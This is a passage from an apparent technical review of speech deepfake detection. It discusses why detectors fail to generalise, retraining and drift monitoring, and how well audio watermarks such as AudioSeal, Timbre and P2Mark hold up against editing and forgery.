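If unfamiliar data are the problem, the obvious remedy is to collect more data. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that this can't keep up, roughly as follows:

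1. Many conditions affect how a recording sounds, including the microphone, the room, the codec, the platform's processing, the speaking style, the language, the accent and the generator.
2. These conditions occur together, so the number of combinations is the product of the number of options for each.
3. Collecting data adds examples a few combinations at a time, while each new codec or generator creates a new combination with everything that already exists.
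4. The gap between the combinations that exist and those in the training data therefore keeps growing. They call this gap the coverage debt.
5. Attackers can look for the gaps, so a detector's worst performance matters more for security than its average.

For example, 10 microphones, 10 kinds of background, 10 codecs, 10 languages and 50 generators make 500,000 combinations. At 100 clips per combination, a developer would need 50 million clips, plus another million for each new generator.

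The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if a detector needs examples of most combinations, and often it doesn't. Developers can simulate codecs and rooms in software, as Hong and colleagues did with noise, and the ASVspoof 5 entrants recognised many unseen generators. When Singh and colleagues removed pairs of training generators, only one of the six pairs made much difference to the self-supervised detector's performance. Generators that don't exist yet are the hardest to prepare for.

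Berisha and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that speech recognition works in new conditions because words and speech sounds have a stable structure that a system can learn once. A deepfake detector instead looks for small leftover differences between real and synthetic speech, which vary from one condition to the next. The disagreement is about how much the traces left by different generators have in common.

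As evidence, Berisha and colleagues reanalysed results from *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025), which tested three self-supervised detectors on 164 synthesisers, pairing each synthesiser with nine collections of real speech. They grouped the results by year and by type of real speech. Errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022, and much higher for 2024. Meetings, interviews and social media were the hardest settings, and read speech was the easiest.

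The effect of the real speech is clear in Kwok and colleagues' results for the best of the three detectors:

| Real speech in the test | Average EER over 164 synthesisers | EER on the hardest synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| News-style sentences read aloud (VCTK) | 1% | 31% |
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 3% | 43% |
| Social media (In-the-Wild) | 8% | 65% |
| Celebrity interviews (FakeAVCeleb) | 12% | 75% |
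| Meetings, one distant microphone | 14% | 90% |

Every row uses the same synthesisers, so only the real speech can explain why the average error rises from 1% to 14%. The detector's training data included ASVspoof 2019, whose real speech comes from VCTK, the collection with the lowest error. A detector that seems to fail on an unfamiliar generator can therefore be failing partly because it does not recognise unfamiliar real speech. One remedy King discusses is to rely less on examples of fakes and more on a good model of real speech, but such a model would need to cover meetings and interviews too.

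The detector's average scores look acceptable in most settings, but it fails against the hardest synthesiser in all of them. Attackers who adapt to a detector do more damage than its average scores would indicate.

The rise in errors for 2024 is weaker evidence that newer generators are harder to detect. The years refer to when the datasets were published, and a 2024 dataset can include older generators. Only 35 of the 164 synthesisers come from 2024 datasets. Six of these belong to a collection of speech passed through neural codecs, and another six to a collection that includes partly fake recordings. Both differ from ordinary synthetic speech in ways that cause detection errors whatever the age of the generator. The detectors had also trained mainly on 2019 data, so the comparison includes error rates for detectors trained on old generators and tested on new ones, but none for detectors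 both trained and tested on new ones. It therefore can't show whether newer generators are harder to detect or just different from those in the training data.

### Can both arguments be right?

The finding that hardness barely mattered is mostly compatible with the coverage debt argument. Müller and colleagues' 2024 comparison suggests that fakes are easy to detect once a detector has trained on similar data. Berisha and colleagues argue that developers will never have similar data for every fake. If both are right, a detector could always need just one update to perform well and still be out of date most of the time.

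Berisha and colleagues also claim that real and synthetic speech increasingly overlap, leaving errors that no amount of data can remove. Müller and colleagues found almost no sign of this, but they tested fakes from 2022 or earlier, so their results can't rule it out for today's generators. In the more recent F5-TTS experiment, a retrained detector could still recognise almost all of the updated speech. But that experiment covered only one open generator in clean audiobook conditions, and a phone call could hide more of the signs that speech is synthetic.

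### Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

If real and synthetic speech overlapped, there would be a mathematical limit on how well any detector could tell them apart. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) derived this limit for text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but it applies equally to speech. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic recordings.

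A detection rule flags some share of the fakes and some share of the real recordings. TV is the largest gap between those shares that any possible rule can achieve. It is 0 if real and synthetic recordings follow the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap.

A detector that flags a share *x* of real recordings can therefore catch at most *x* + TV of the fakes, and never more than all of them. Averaging this maximum over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives a limit on AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking):

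**AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

The same reasoning gives a minimum EER of (1 − TV)/2. Some examples:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible EER |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% |
| 0.98 | 0.9998 | 1% |

Useful detection thus requires very little overlap. To catch 90% of fakes while flagging only 1% of real recordings, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

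Sadasivan and colleagues expect total variation distance (TV) to fall as generators improve, and their estimates for text did fall as GPT-2 models became larger. Nobody can calculate TV exactly for real speech, but it is at least the share of fakes a detector catches minus the share of real clips it flags. For Neural Defend's detector, this minimum is about 0.75 on ML-ITW and 0.998 on ASVspoof 5.

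These figures allow for good detectors, but they describe collections of files, including accidental differences between recordings. The network that used only the opening silences had an EER of 15.1%, which implies a TV of about 0.70 without any evidence from the speech. The real and synthetic voices themselves could overlap more than these minimums suggest.

The limit also assumes an ideal detector that uses the exact distributions of real and fake recordings. A detector tested on a new generator doesn't have that information, so it can fail even when the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is close to 1. The limit therefore can't explain the near-chance results on fakes that other detectors recognise easily. It would matter more if detectors trained on a generator's own output began to fail.

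*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) supports a less pessimistic reading. It shows that the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as a detector receives more independent samples. For speech, this means a longer recording can reveal a difference too small to notice in a short one.

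Suppose a faint cue appears in 60% of one-second stretches of synthetic speech and 40% of real ones, and each second is independent of the others. For a single second, TV is 0.2 and the AUROC can't exceed 0.68. If a detector counts the cue over 25 seconds, TV rises to about 0.69 and the AUROC limit to about 0.95. After 100 seconds, TV is about 0.96 and the limit is above 0.99.

In real speech, neighbouring seconds aren't independent samples, because they share the same speaker, microphone and generator. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to samples that aren't independent. But each extra second helps less when it mostly repeats earlier audio, and a longer call won't help if a phone codec removes the cue entirely.

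## Can retraining and early access to new generators close the gap?

A detector would not have to recognise unfamiliar generators if its developer could update it fast enough. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) compare the contest between deepfakes and detectors to the one between viruses and antivirus software. They point out that audio generators need relatively little computing power and that speech data are easy to collect. This helps attackers, but it also lets defenders train new detectors quickly. If they are right, developers can tolerate a backlog of generators their detectors don't yet cover, as long as they soon cover the ones attackers actually use.

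### How much new speech does an update need?

An update may need only a few hours of speech. In *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025) started with a large self-supervised detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. They tested it on MLAAD, a collection of synthetic speech whose maintainers add generators with each version. They then fine-tuned copies of the detector on speech from older or newer groups of generators, plus an equal amount of real speech. The original detector had an EER of 6.42% on the newest group, and the table gives each fine-tuned copy's EER on the same group.

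| Synthetic speech added | From the oldest group | From the second-newest group | From the newest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 6.38% | 6.37% | 6.35% |
| 2 hours | 6.39% | 5.64% | 5.36% |
| 4 hours | 5.92% | 3.22% | 2.23% |
| 8 hours | 3.99% | 1.52% | 0.57% |

Speech from the second-newest group of generators worked nearly as well as speech from the newest, perhaps because both groups use similar techniques, such as diffusion. A developer may therefore not need samples from every new generator. Even speech from the oldest group helped somewhat, probably because the real speech added with it came from the same collection as the real speech in the test.

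The test was fairly easy because the fine-tuning and test clips came from the same generators and possibly the same speakers. The researchers also trained the detector for five passes over each set, so larger sets meant more training as well as more examples. Eight hours is best read as a rough guide to what an update needs under good conditions.

### Which data help most?

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) measured the effect of adding sources separately from the effect of adding generators. A source is a collection of real speech used to make the fakes. In one experiment they used four voice cloners and varied the number of sources from one to eight. In another they used two sources and varied the number of generators from one to 16. They tested every detector on ten other datasets.

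For the same total number of training clips, detectors did better when the clips came from more sources. An eighth of the clips from each of eight sources worked better than all the clips from one, and 2,500 clips from each of 16 generators worked better than 40,000 from one.

More sources consistently lowered the EER but sometimes reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. More generators raised accuracy at that threshold but affected the EER less consistently. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on varied sources helps a detector learn what real speech is like, while training on varied generators makes it more confident about fakes. If so, a developer who adds each new generator to the training data would also need to add new real speech.

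To combine the two measures, they used the harmonic mean of the EER and the error rate at the fixed threshold:

**combined error = 2 × EER × (1 − accuracy) / (EER + 1 − accuracy)**

This error followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of sources or generators cut it by roughly the same proportion. But the curves are based on only four source counts and five generator counts, so they are weak evidence of how much a hundredth generator would help.

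Huang and colleagues next combined 12 public datasets, about 6,400 hours of audio. Training on all of it gave an average EER of 3.29% over ten test sets. They then kept at most 500 fake clips from each combination of source and generator, along with a proportionate amount of real speech. Training on this subset, about 3% of the data, lowered the EER to 2.77%. Training on all the data but sampling the combinations more evenly lowered it further, to 2.34%.

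Simple pooling did worse because the largest datasets dominated training. On one test set, the EER rose from 12.57% to 16.18% when the pool grew from six datasets to eight. On CFAD, a Chinese dataset, the EER never fell below 13% with any method, including better selection.

For a more current test, the same team generated 5,000 clips with each of nine commercial services, including Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. Their largest detector, trained on a new pool of 12,000 hours, caught 96.01% of the clips. An earlier detector, which other researchers had trained on 74,000 hours of simply pooled data, caught 86.31%. The biggest improvement was on Alibaba's Qwen3, where the detection rate rose from 39.88% to 87.32%. The new detector did worst on ElevenLabs, catching 86.30%.

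The test contained no real speech, so it can't show whether the new detector also raised more false alarms. The 12,000 hours also included speech that the team had made with seven recent generators, so some of the improvement may have come from those newer examples rather than from better selection.

### When new data make a detector worse

Lopez and colleagues, at Intel Labs, found that adding a good dataset can help on some tests and hurt on others. They first trained a detector on ASVspoof 2019 and a collection of their own, whose fakes came from 28 vocoders. They then added part of ASVspoof 5. In a third version, they left ASVspoof 5 out of the training data but used a separate detector, trained only on ASVspoof 5, as a teacher. The EERs were as follows:

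| Test data | Without ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 added | ASVspoof 5 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021, hidden logical access clips | 8.06% | 6.30% | 7.82% |
| MLAAD, with matching real speech | 13.33% | 5.75% | 4.42% |
| In-the-Wild | 2.12% | 3.33% | 3.19% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 19.26% | 13.33% | 4.34% |

The added data helped on three of these tests, but the result on ASVspoof 5 was disappointing because a detector trained on ASVspoof 5 alone reached an EER of 3.57%. On In-the-Wild the EER rose, and in two other runs with ASVspoof 5 data it reached 6.85% and 8.52%. Between the first two versions, the researchers also changed how they added noise and echo, so the new data may not explain the whole difference.

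The original detector had recognised nearly all the fakes in ASVspoof 5, and its errors came from classifying compressed real speech as fake. A developer who saw only the EER of 19.26% might have looked for samples of the new generators, when the detector mainly needed more varied real recordings.

### Forgetting older generators

Training on new data can also make a detector worse at recognising older fakes, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gottardis, Tamiazzo and Milani showed this in *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection* (2026), using a small detector with an EER of 9.74% on ASVspoof 2019. When they retrained it on In-the-Wild alone, its EER on that dataset fell from 50.3% to 0.28%, but its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose to 43.8%. Retraining on a Mandarin dataset raised the ASVspoof 2019 figure to 71.8%, much worse than the 50% expected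 from guessing.

Continual learning is the study of how to update a model without this loss. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) groups the methods into three families: limiting how far an update changes the model, adding new components for the new data, and replay, which mixes stored examples of old data into each update.

Gottardis and colleagues left the detector unchanged and trained a small "translator" that makes the features of new recordings resemble those of the original training data. The EER stayed at 9.74% on ASVspoof 2019 and was 10.64% on In-the-Wild. The translator therefore prevented forgetting, but the detector was much less accurate on the new data than after full retraining. Since performance on the old data didn't change at all, the old recordings presumably bypassed the translator, so someone would have to decide whether to use it on an unknown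 clip.

Replay is simpler and seems to work well. In *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?*, Xiao and Vu (2026) trained three detectors on 19 TTS systems in sequence. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with three strategies, including a replay method that kept a fixed number of old clips, drawn evenly from earlier systems. Replay generally gave the lowest average error, whatever the order of the systems. A method that penalised the updated detector when its outputs differed from the previous version's was much more sensitive to the order when the detector was small.

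Retraining without replay doesn't always cause forgetting. In Wang, Ge and Yamagishi's experiment, retraining on eight hours of speech from the newest generators also lowered the EER on the oldest group, from 0.40% to 0.05%. But they used a much larger detector, changed it very gradually, and tested old and new generators against the same collection of real speech. A developer can check for forgetting by testing each update on old fakes and many kinds of real speech before releasing it.

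The most direct evidence that regular updates improve detection comes from images and video. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested successive versions of a detector that their company, BitMind, continually updates with new fakes. On fakes from generators missing from the oldest version's training data, AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The company was testing its own product, and the study doesn't cover voice.

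### Can a developer tell when an update is due?

A developer can't measure error rates on live calls without knowing which calls are fake. Drift monitoring measures how much incoming audio differs from data already familiar to the detector. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi compared the detector's internal features for each generator's speech with those for older fakes. Speech from newer generators tended to differ more. But on one set of 12 generators, the difference grew even though their largest detector made no errors. Greater drift therefore doesn't always mean that the detector will miss more fakes.

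Their method also requires a batch of clips already known to be fake. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, removed this requirement. Their monitor works on each clip as follows:

1. It takes the detector's internal representation of the clip, a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. It measures how far this representation lies from those of the real training clips, and separately from those of the fake ones, allowing for how widely each group spreads.
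3. It counts the clip as close to a group if the distance is within the range that covers 95% of that group's own training clips.
4. If the clip is close to exactly one group, the detector's verdict stands. If it is close to both or neither, the monitor sends it for review.

One detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 61.72% of the fakes in In-the-Wild before the monitor was added, and only 0.02% without an alert afterward. But the monitor sent 79.5% of all the clips in that collection for review, and that share ranged from 58% to 91% across the four detectors tested. The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because sending every clip for review would have stopped all the fakes.

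The two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 also triggered alerts on about 80% of that benchmark's evaluation clips, partly because real recordings had drifted too. Prokeš and colleagues chose a cautious threshold, and a looser one would raise fewer alerts. Still, a bank using the monitor would struggle to tell a new voice cloner from a new phone codec. The developer would also have to find out which flagged clips are fake before retraining.

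### What have voice companies shared?

A voice company can spare detector developers this search by giving them labelled speech from its generator. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* reported in July 2024 that ElevenLabs would give Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, access to its data and models. By March 2025, Reality Defender had added over 295 hours of ElevenLabs speech to its training data, about a fifth of the total, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

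In ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender*, Reality Defender calls the effect "transformative" and says the arrangement covers existing and future models, but the piece gives no error rates from before or after the agreement. The agreement could have helped Reality Defender recognise v3 speech, but neither company's claims in the piece show whether it did. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that hundreds of hours of speech from one company may help a detector less than a few hours from each of many, although ElevenLabs' speech includes several languages and models.

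Reality Defender has since made similar agreements with other voice companies. In April 2025 it arranged to train on speech from PlayAI's models, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection partnerships span AI, academia, C-suite and celebrity content*. It announced early access to Hume AI's models that August, according to the same outlet's *Reality Defender partners with Hume AI for early access*.

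NVIDIA confirms that it gave Pindrop early access to Magpie TTS Zeroshot, which clones a voice from a five-second sample. Shahbuddin (2025) writes in *Pindrop Collaborates with NVIDIA to Protect Against Unauthorized Voice Cloning* that NVIDIA held back the cloning feature until safeguards were ready. Pindrop reports that its existing detector caught just over 90% of the synthetic samples in a first test. The company then generated another 8,000 clips, about 11 hours of speech, added noise and compression, and retrained the detector. Detection rose to 99.2%.

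This is a company's claim about its own product, but it is plausible because Wang, Ge and Yamagishi saw a similar improvement with eight hours of speech. The false positive rate is less clear. Shahbuddin reports "false accept rates" below 1% and defines them as the share of synthetic samples that the detector calls genuine. The rate can't be that low under this definition, because the detector missed nearly 10% of synthetic samples. Shahbuddin may have meant the share of real speech that the detector flagged, which would make the result considerably more useful.

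### How far behind is a regularly updated detector?

A simple model shows what early access can achieve. Suppose *m* new generators appear each month, a developer retrains the detector every *T* months, and each update takes *L* months to reach users. A new generator waits *T*/2 months on average for the next retraining and another *L* months for deployment. The average number of generators that the detector doesn't yet cover is therefore:

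**m × (L + T/2)**

With four new generators a month, retraining every three months and one month for deployment, an average of 4 × (1 + 1.5) = 10 generators are uncovered. The number falls to four just after each update and rises to 16 just before the next one. Monthly retraining would lower the average to six. Constant retraining would leave four uncovered, because each update takes a month to deploy.

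Early access lets a detector's developer prepare for a generator before attackers can use it. In this example, four months' notice would always be enough for the detector to cover a generator at release, even if the generator just missed a scheduled retraining. One month would be enough if the developer retrained specially, as Pindrop did. If the makers of three of the four generators released each month gave enough notice, the average number uncovered would fall from 10 to 2.5, but an attacker would still need only one uncovered generator that works.

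The model oversimplifies by treating every new generator as undetectable until the update and fully detectable afterwards. Pindrop's detector caught most of NVIDIA's cloned speech before retraining, and Xiao and Vu found that detectors often recognised a new TTS system after training on one or two others built from the same voice recordings. The number of generators that pose a real problem may therefore be well below 10.

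The model also assumes that the developer gets samples as soon as a generator appears. If finding and labelling samples takes another two months, the average rises from 10 to 18. Even immediate access to samples doesn't guarantee an update. ElevenLabs had unlimited v3 speech from the start but still left its public classifier unreliable on it.

Detector developers can download an open model and generate as much training speech as they like, as Huang and colleagues did with F5-TTS, without anyone's cooperation. But unless the model's maker shares it before release, attackers get it on the same day as detector developers, and the whole delay of *L* + *T*/2 remains.

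Private modifications are harder to handle. Further training of F5-TTS was enough to make Shin and colleagues' detector less accurate. Xiao and Vu also found that a generator's training recordings affected detection at least as much as its architecture. Fine-tuning an open model on new voices may therefore produce what is, to a detector, a new generator. If one in four generators stayed hidden, 12 more would accumulate every year, however often the developer retrained. The developer's first samples might be recordings of a fraud, and somebody would have to recognise them as fake before the developer could train on them.

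## Do watermarks built into the generator do better?

Even a developer who retrains a detector every month will miss some generators, especially private ones. A watermark avoids this problem because its decoder detects a signal that the generator's developer added, rather than having to recognise synthetic speech. Making the voice more realistic doesn't weaken that signal.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*, trained two watermarking systems on the ASVspoof 2019 training data and tested them on the evaluation set, where most of the generators are absent from the training data. Both systems had an EER of 0% on unaltered clips. Watermark detection can therefore work on speech from a new generator, as long as the developer adds the mark and it survives until someone checks the clip.

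### How AudioSeal adds and finds a mark

AudioSeal is a watermark that Meta developed with the French research institute Inria. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe its two neural networks, an embedder that adds the mark and a decoder that finds it. They trained the two together on 4,500 hours of speech, one second at a time:

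1. The embedder receives a second of speech (16,000 samples) and produces a faint signal of the same length. Adding this signal to the speech marks it.
2. The training program picks five windows of a tenth of a second and takes the mark out of most of them, by restoring the original speech, inserting silence or substituting another recording. The decoder therefore has to learn where the mark is as well as whether there is one.
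3. The program alters the sound, for example with noise, echo, filtering or compression. It most often picks the alterations that the decoder handles worst.
4. The decoder estimates the probability that each sample carries the mark.
5. The program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes and the audible difference between marked and original speech.

The last step involves a compromise, since a louder mark is easier to find but also easier to hear. AudioSeal exploits auditory masking, the tendency of a sound to hide a quieter one at the same moment and in the same frequency range. The program divides the speech and the mark into short windows and frequency bands. For each piece it calculates:

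**l = loudness of the mark − loudness of the speech**

It then sums the values of *l*, giving much more weight to the largest, so training focuses on the places where a listener would be most likely to hear the mark. In a listening test, marked speech scored 77 out of 100 and the originals 80, a difference within the margin of error.

To check a clip, the decoder averages its estimates over all the samples and reports a mark if the average exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. The individual estimates show which part of the clip is marked. When only one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the stretch the decoder identified matched the marked second almost exactly (an overlap of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). Neural Defend's detector, by contrast, caught only 4% of clips that were less than a tenth synthetic.

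AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies the version of the generator, but this part is less reliable. With 10,000 possible versions and audio edited in a range of ways, the decoder found the mark and identified the right version for 56.4% of clips.

San Roman and colleagues tested detection on unedited clips and after 14 kinds of edit. AudioSeal's average accuracy was 96%, compared with 85% for WavMark, an earlier watermark from Microsoft. Its lowest accuracy was 61%, after a filter removed the low frequencies. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold for each edit afterwards.

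The researchers also compared AudioSeal with a classifier like the one Meta had reported for Voicebox. Both perfectly separated Voicebox speech from original recordings. When the real recordings had passed through a vocoder, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, while AudioSeal's stayed at 100%. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise vocoder traces. AudioSeal had an advantage because the researchers could watermark every Voicebox clip in the test. A developer who releases a detector with a generator can have the same advantage, but nobody could watermark the output of an attacker's own generator this way.

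### How many bits have to match?

Many watermarks have no separate output for detection. Their decoder always returns a string of bits, even for unmarked speech, and the evaluator counts how many match the expected message. If unmarked speech produced random bits, the chance of a false match would be:

**false match rate = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, e)] / 2ⁿ**

Here *n* is the length of the message, *e* is the number of wrong bits the evaluator tolerates, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*.

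| Message length | Bits that must match | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 16 | 14 | 1 in 478 |
| 16 | 13 | 1 in 94 |
| 32 | 28 | 1 in about 104,000 |

Tolerating wrong bits helps a detector recognise a damaged watermark, but it can also bring back false alarms. In the example of a bank that receives a million calls, 100 of them clones, requiring at least 13 of 16 bits to match would wrongly flag about 10,600 genuine calls, slightly more than the detector with a 1% error rate. Requiring at least 28 of 32 would wrongly flag about ten.

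Real decoders may do worse than this calculation suggests. San Roman and colleagues point out that earlier developers never trained their decoders on unmarked audio, so the bits they decode from it may not be random.

### Putting the mark in the model's weights

AudioSeal adds its mark after the generator has produced the speech. That works for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can skip the marking step. For their research in *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) generated speech with six open systems and turned off the built-in marking.

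Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, instead put the mark into the weights of the vocoder or codec decoder that produces the final waveform. Before release, the developer chooses a message and calculates new weights:

**W = W₀ + BSA**

W₀ are the original weights, and B and A are small matrices that the developer trains once. S is a diagonal matrix whose values depend on the message, so the developer can change the message without retraining. The developer releases only the combined weights W, and the code contains no separate marking step that a user could delete.

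Training for a readable mark can conflict with training for good speech. When a training adjustment would improve the speech but make the mark harder to read, P2Mark removes the conflicting part. In tests on 1,000 clips, the decoder recovered 16-bit messages perfectly. The vocoder's score on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, fell only from 3.25 to 3.21.

A longer message would allow fewer false matches, but it lowers audio quality. With 32 bits, the vocoder's PESQ score fell to 3.04, and training had trouble converging at 64 bits. The watermark also failed under some edits. Strong white noise reduced the share of correct bits to between 55% and 60%, and removing the high frequencies reduced it to 50%, which is what guessing would give.

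P2Mark makes casual removal harder, but Ren and colleagues tested it against edits to the audio, not changes to the model, and they leave attacks that exploit full access to the system for future work. Someone with an open model can train it further or replace its waveform decoder, and the mark might not survive either change.

### Which companies mark their speech?

ElevenLabs adopted Google's SynthID watermark in June 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, released the same month, also marks its synthetic speech with SynthID. The mark is in the waveform, so stripping the file's metadata doesn't remove it.

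People can upload an audio clip to the Gemini app and ask whether Google AI created or altered it, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a separate portal that can highlight the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark. By that 2025 announcement, Google had watermarked over 10 billion items, including images, text and video as well as audio.

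Google says the watermark remains detectable after "a range of transformations". A buyer would need error rates for phone calls, re-recordings and unmarked speech to compare it with AudioSeal.

Resemble AI's open-source voice cloner, Chatterbox, adds a watermark called PerTh to every clip by default. Müller and Debus, one of whom works at Resemble, expect that this has put a large amount of marked speech into circulation. Users can turn the watermark off, so it mostly helps detect clips made by people who don't know about it or don't mind it.

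Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) report in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that Meta has used AudioSeal in its public AI products. They tested it on five clips from AudioGen, Meta's sound-effect generator. The decoder found the mark in all five originals, in one after they added noise, and in none after they changed the playback speed. San Roman and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy on speech played 25% faster. Five clips of sound effects are weak evidence about speech, but the difference shows how much a result can depend on the material, the exact edit and the threshold.

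### Watermarks and detectors on the same clips

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between watermarks and detectors. They tested two watermarks, AudioSeal and Timbre, and two detectors, AASIST and a version of it with self-supervised features. Timbre repeats its message in the spectrum of each short slice of sound. The researchers trained or used all four on ASVspoof 2019 data, then altered the test clips in 17 ways. The table gives the EERs for some of these alterations and the average for all 17.

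| Alteration | Timbre | AudioSeal | Self-supervised detector | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 0.83% |
| Background noise | 1.31% | 2.91% | 1.73% | 17.84% |
| Room echo | 0.00% | 57.08% | 4.41% | 35.49% |
| Opus, a codec for internet calls | 17.35% | 47.38% | 27.55% | 36.27% |
| DAC, a neural codec | 0.01% | 97.40% | 0.27% | 1.66% |
| WavTokenizer, a neural codec | 50.12% | 60.95% | 15.92% | 17.84% |
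| Change of speed | 0.00% | 0.03% | 44.42% | 66.53% |
| Change of pitch | 52.62% | 47.30% | 48.36% | 66.12% |
| Average of all 17 | 8.87% | 24.29% | 12.41% | 23.77% |

Timbre was the most robust on average, but the choice of watermark mattered more than the choice between watermarks and detectors. AudioSeal did slightly worse than the detector AASIST. AudioSeal's decoder had trained with one neural codec, EnCodec, but another, DAC, reversed nearly all its decisions. Watermarks can therefore fail to generalise to unfamiliar processing, as detectors can with unfamiliar generators.

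The test favoured watermarks because every fake carried a mark, while the detectors had to recognise 11 unseen generators without such help. The researchers also marked the real speech, using a message with the opposite bits, so the decoders only had to tell two messages apart. On an ordinary call, the real speaker's voice has no mark, so a decoder has to tell a damaged mark from no mark.

Both watermarks also had an EER of 0% on ASVspoof 2021 data, most of which had passed through phone or internet lines. This doesn't show that the watermarks would survive a phone call, because the researchers added them after transmission. The Opus result is more relevant to calls and much less encouraging.

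### Which changes damage a mark?

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 22 watermarking schemes. The nine they tested had public code, and they subjected these to 22 types of alteration in 109 configurations, on more than 200,000 clips. They measured the share of message bits the decoder recovered, where 50% is no better than guessing. For digital edits, they also required the altered audio to remain reasonably good.

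| Type of change | Message bits recovered |
|---|---|
| Noise and MP3 compression | At least 70% for AudioSeal, Timbre and two other schemes |
| Loss of high frequencies | Above 80% for four schemes, below 60% for many others |
| Changes of timing | Above 80% for Timbre, WavMark and one other, below 50% for most others |
| Changes of pitch | Below 60% for every scheme |
| Re-recording from half a metre | High for Timbre and WavMark, near 50% for most others |
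| Re-recording from several metres | Below 60% for most schemes |
| Resynthesis by voice conversion | About 50% for every scheme tested |

No scheme survived every test. The re-recording results are rough, with only five clips per scheme, but they matter for phone fraud because someone who plays a marked clone into a handset may damage the mark without knowing it is there. Replay also weakened Neural Defend's detector, so combining a watermark with the detector may not help much.

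Resynthesis is different because it produces new synthetic speech, and there is no particular reason to expect a watermark from the first generator to survive. But a detector can still check for traces of the second generator, so watermarking and detection could complement each other here.

Timbre did survive one kind of resynthesis. When Wen and colleagues trained text-to-speech models on Timbre-marked speech, the models' output carried the mark with nearly 100% of its bits intact. This could help a voice company show that someone had trained an unauthorised copy on its output.

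Wen and colleagues conclude that watermarks are unreliable, partly because nobody can repair them after release. A developer can retrain a detector and run it on older clips, but can't add a better watermark to files already in circulation. Their standard is demanding because they assume an attacker who wants to remove the mark, and someone who puts in as little effort as the maker of the Biden robocall may not try to remove it.

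*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark on 20,000 clips in 25 languages and on English audiobooks. On unaltered audio, each scheme could keep both missed marks and false matches below 1%. The marks mostly survived echo, filtering and speed changes, but often failed after compression with Opus or the neural codecs EnCodec and SoundStream. San Roman and colleagues had reported 98% accuracy for AudioSeal after EnCodec, but the two tests may have used different amounts of compression.

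Liu and colleagues rank AudioSeal as the most robust of the three, but Timbre did better in the other two comparisons. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used AudioSeal's separate detection output, whereas Wu and colleagues read its 16-bit message and had retrained AudioSeal on a much smaller dataset. A company that only needs to know whether its generator made a clip may therefore get better results than the message-based tests suggest.

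Under added noise, the decoders also missed the watermark more often in women's voices than in men's. Results varied by language but showed no consistent difference by age.

### Should the decoder be public?

Public access creates much the same dilemma for watermarks as for detectors. With the decoders' weights, Liu and colleagues could make all three decoders miss every watermark while keeping good audio quality. With access only to the decoders' outputs, they needed many queries, and the watermarks held up well when they limited the number of queries. A company could therefore get real protection by requiring a login and setting a daily limit for a tool like ElevenLabs' Audio Detector.

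San Roman and colleagues likewise recommend publishing the training code but keeping the decoder's weights secret. In their tests, attackers without the weights had to degrade the speech considerably to hide the watermark. Anyone can download the released version of AudioSeal, so a company that wants this protection would have to train a private version. Outsiders would then depend on the company to check a clip and to report its error rates honestly.

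### Forged marks

A forged watermark makes a real recording look synthetic. A politician could add one to an embarrassing recording and then dismiss the recording as a deepfake. Liu and colleagues found forgery difficult for an attacker who knew nothing about the watermarking model or could only query its decoder. But when the embedder is public, as with PerTh and AudioSeal, anyone can use it to mark a real recording. A positive result from a public watermark is therefore weaker evidence that a recording is synthetic than the low rate of accidental matches implies.

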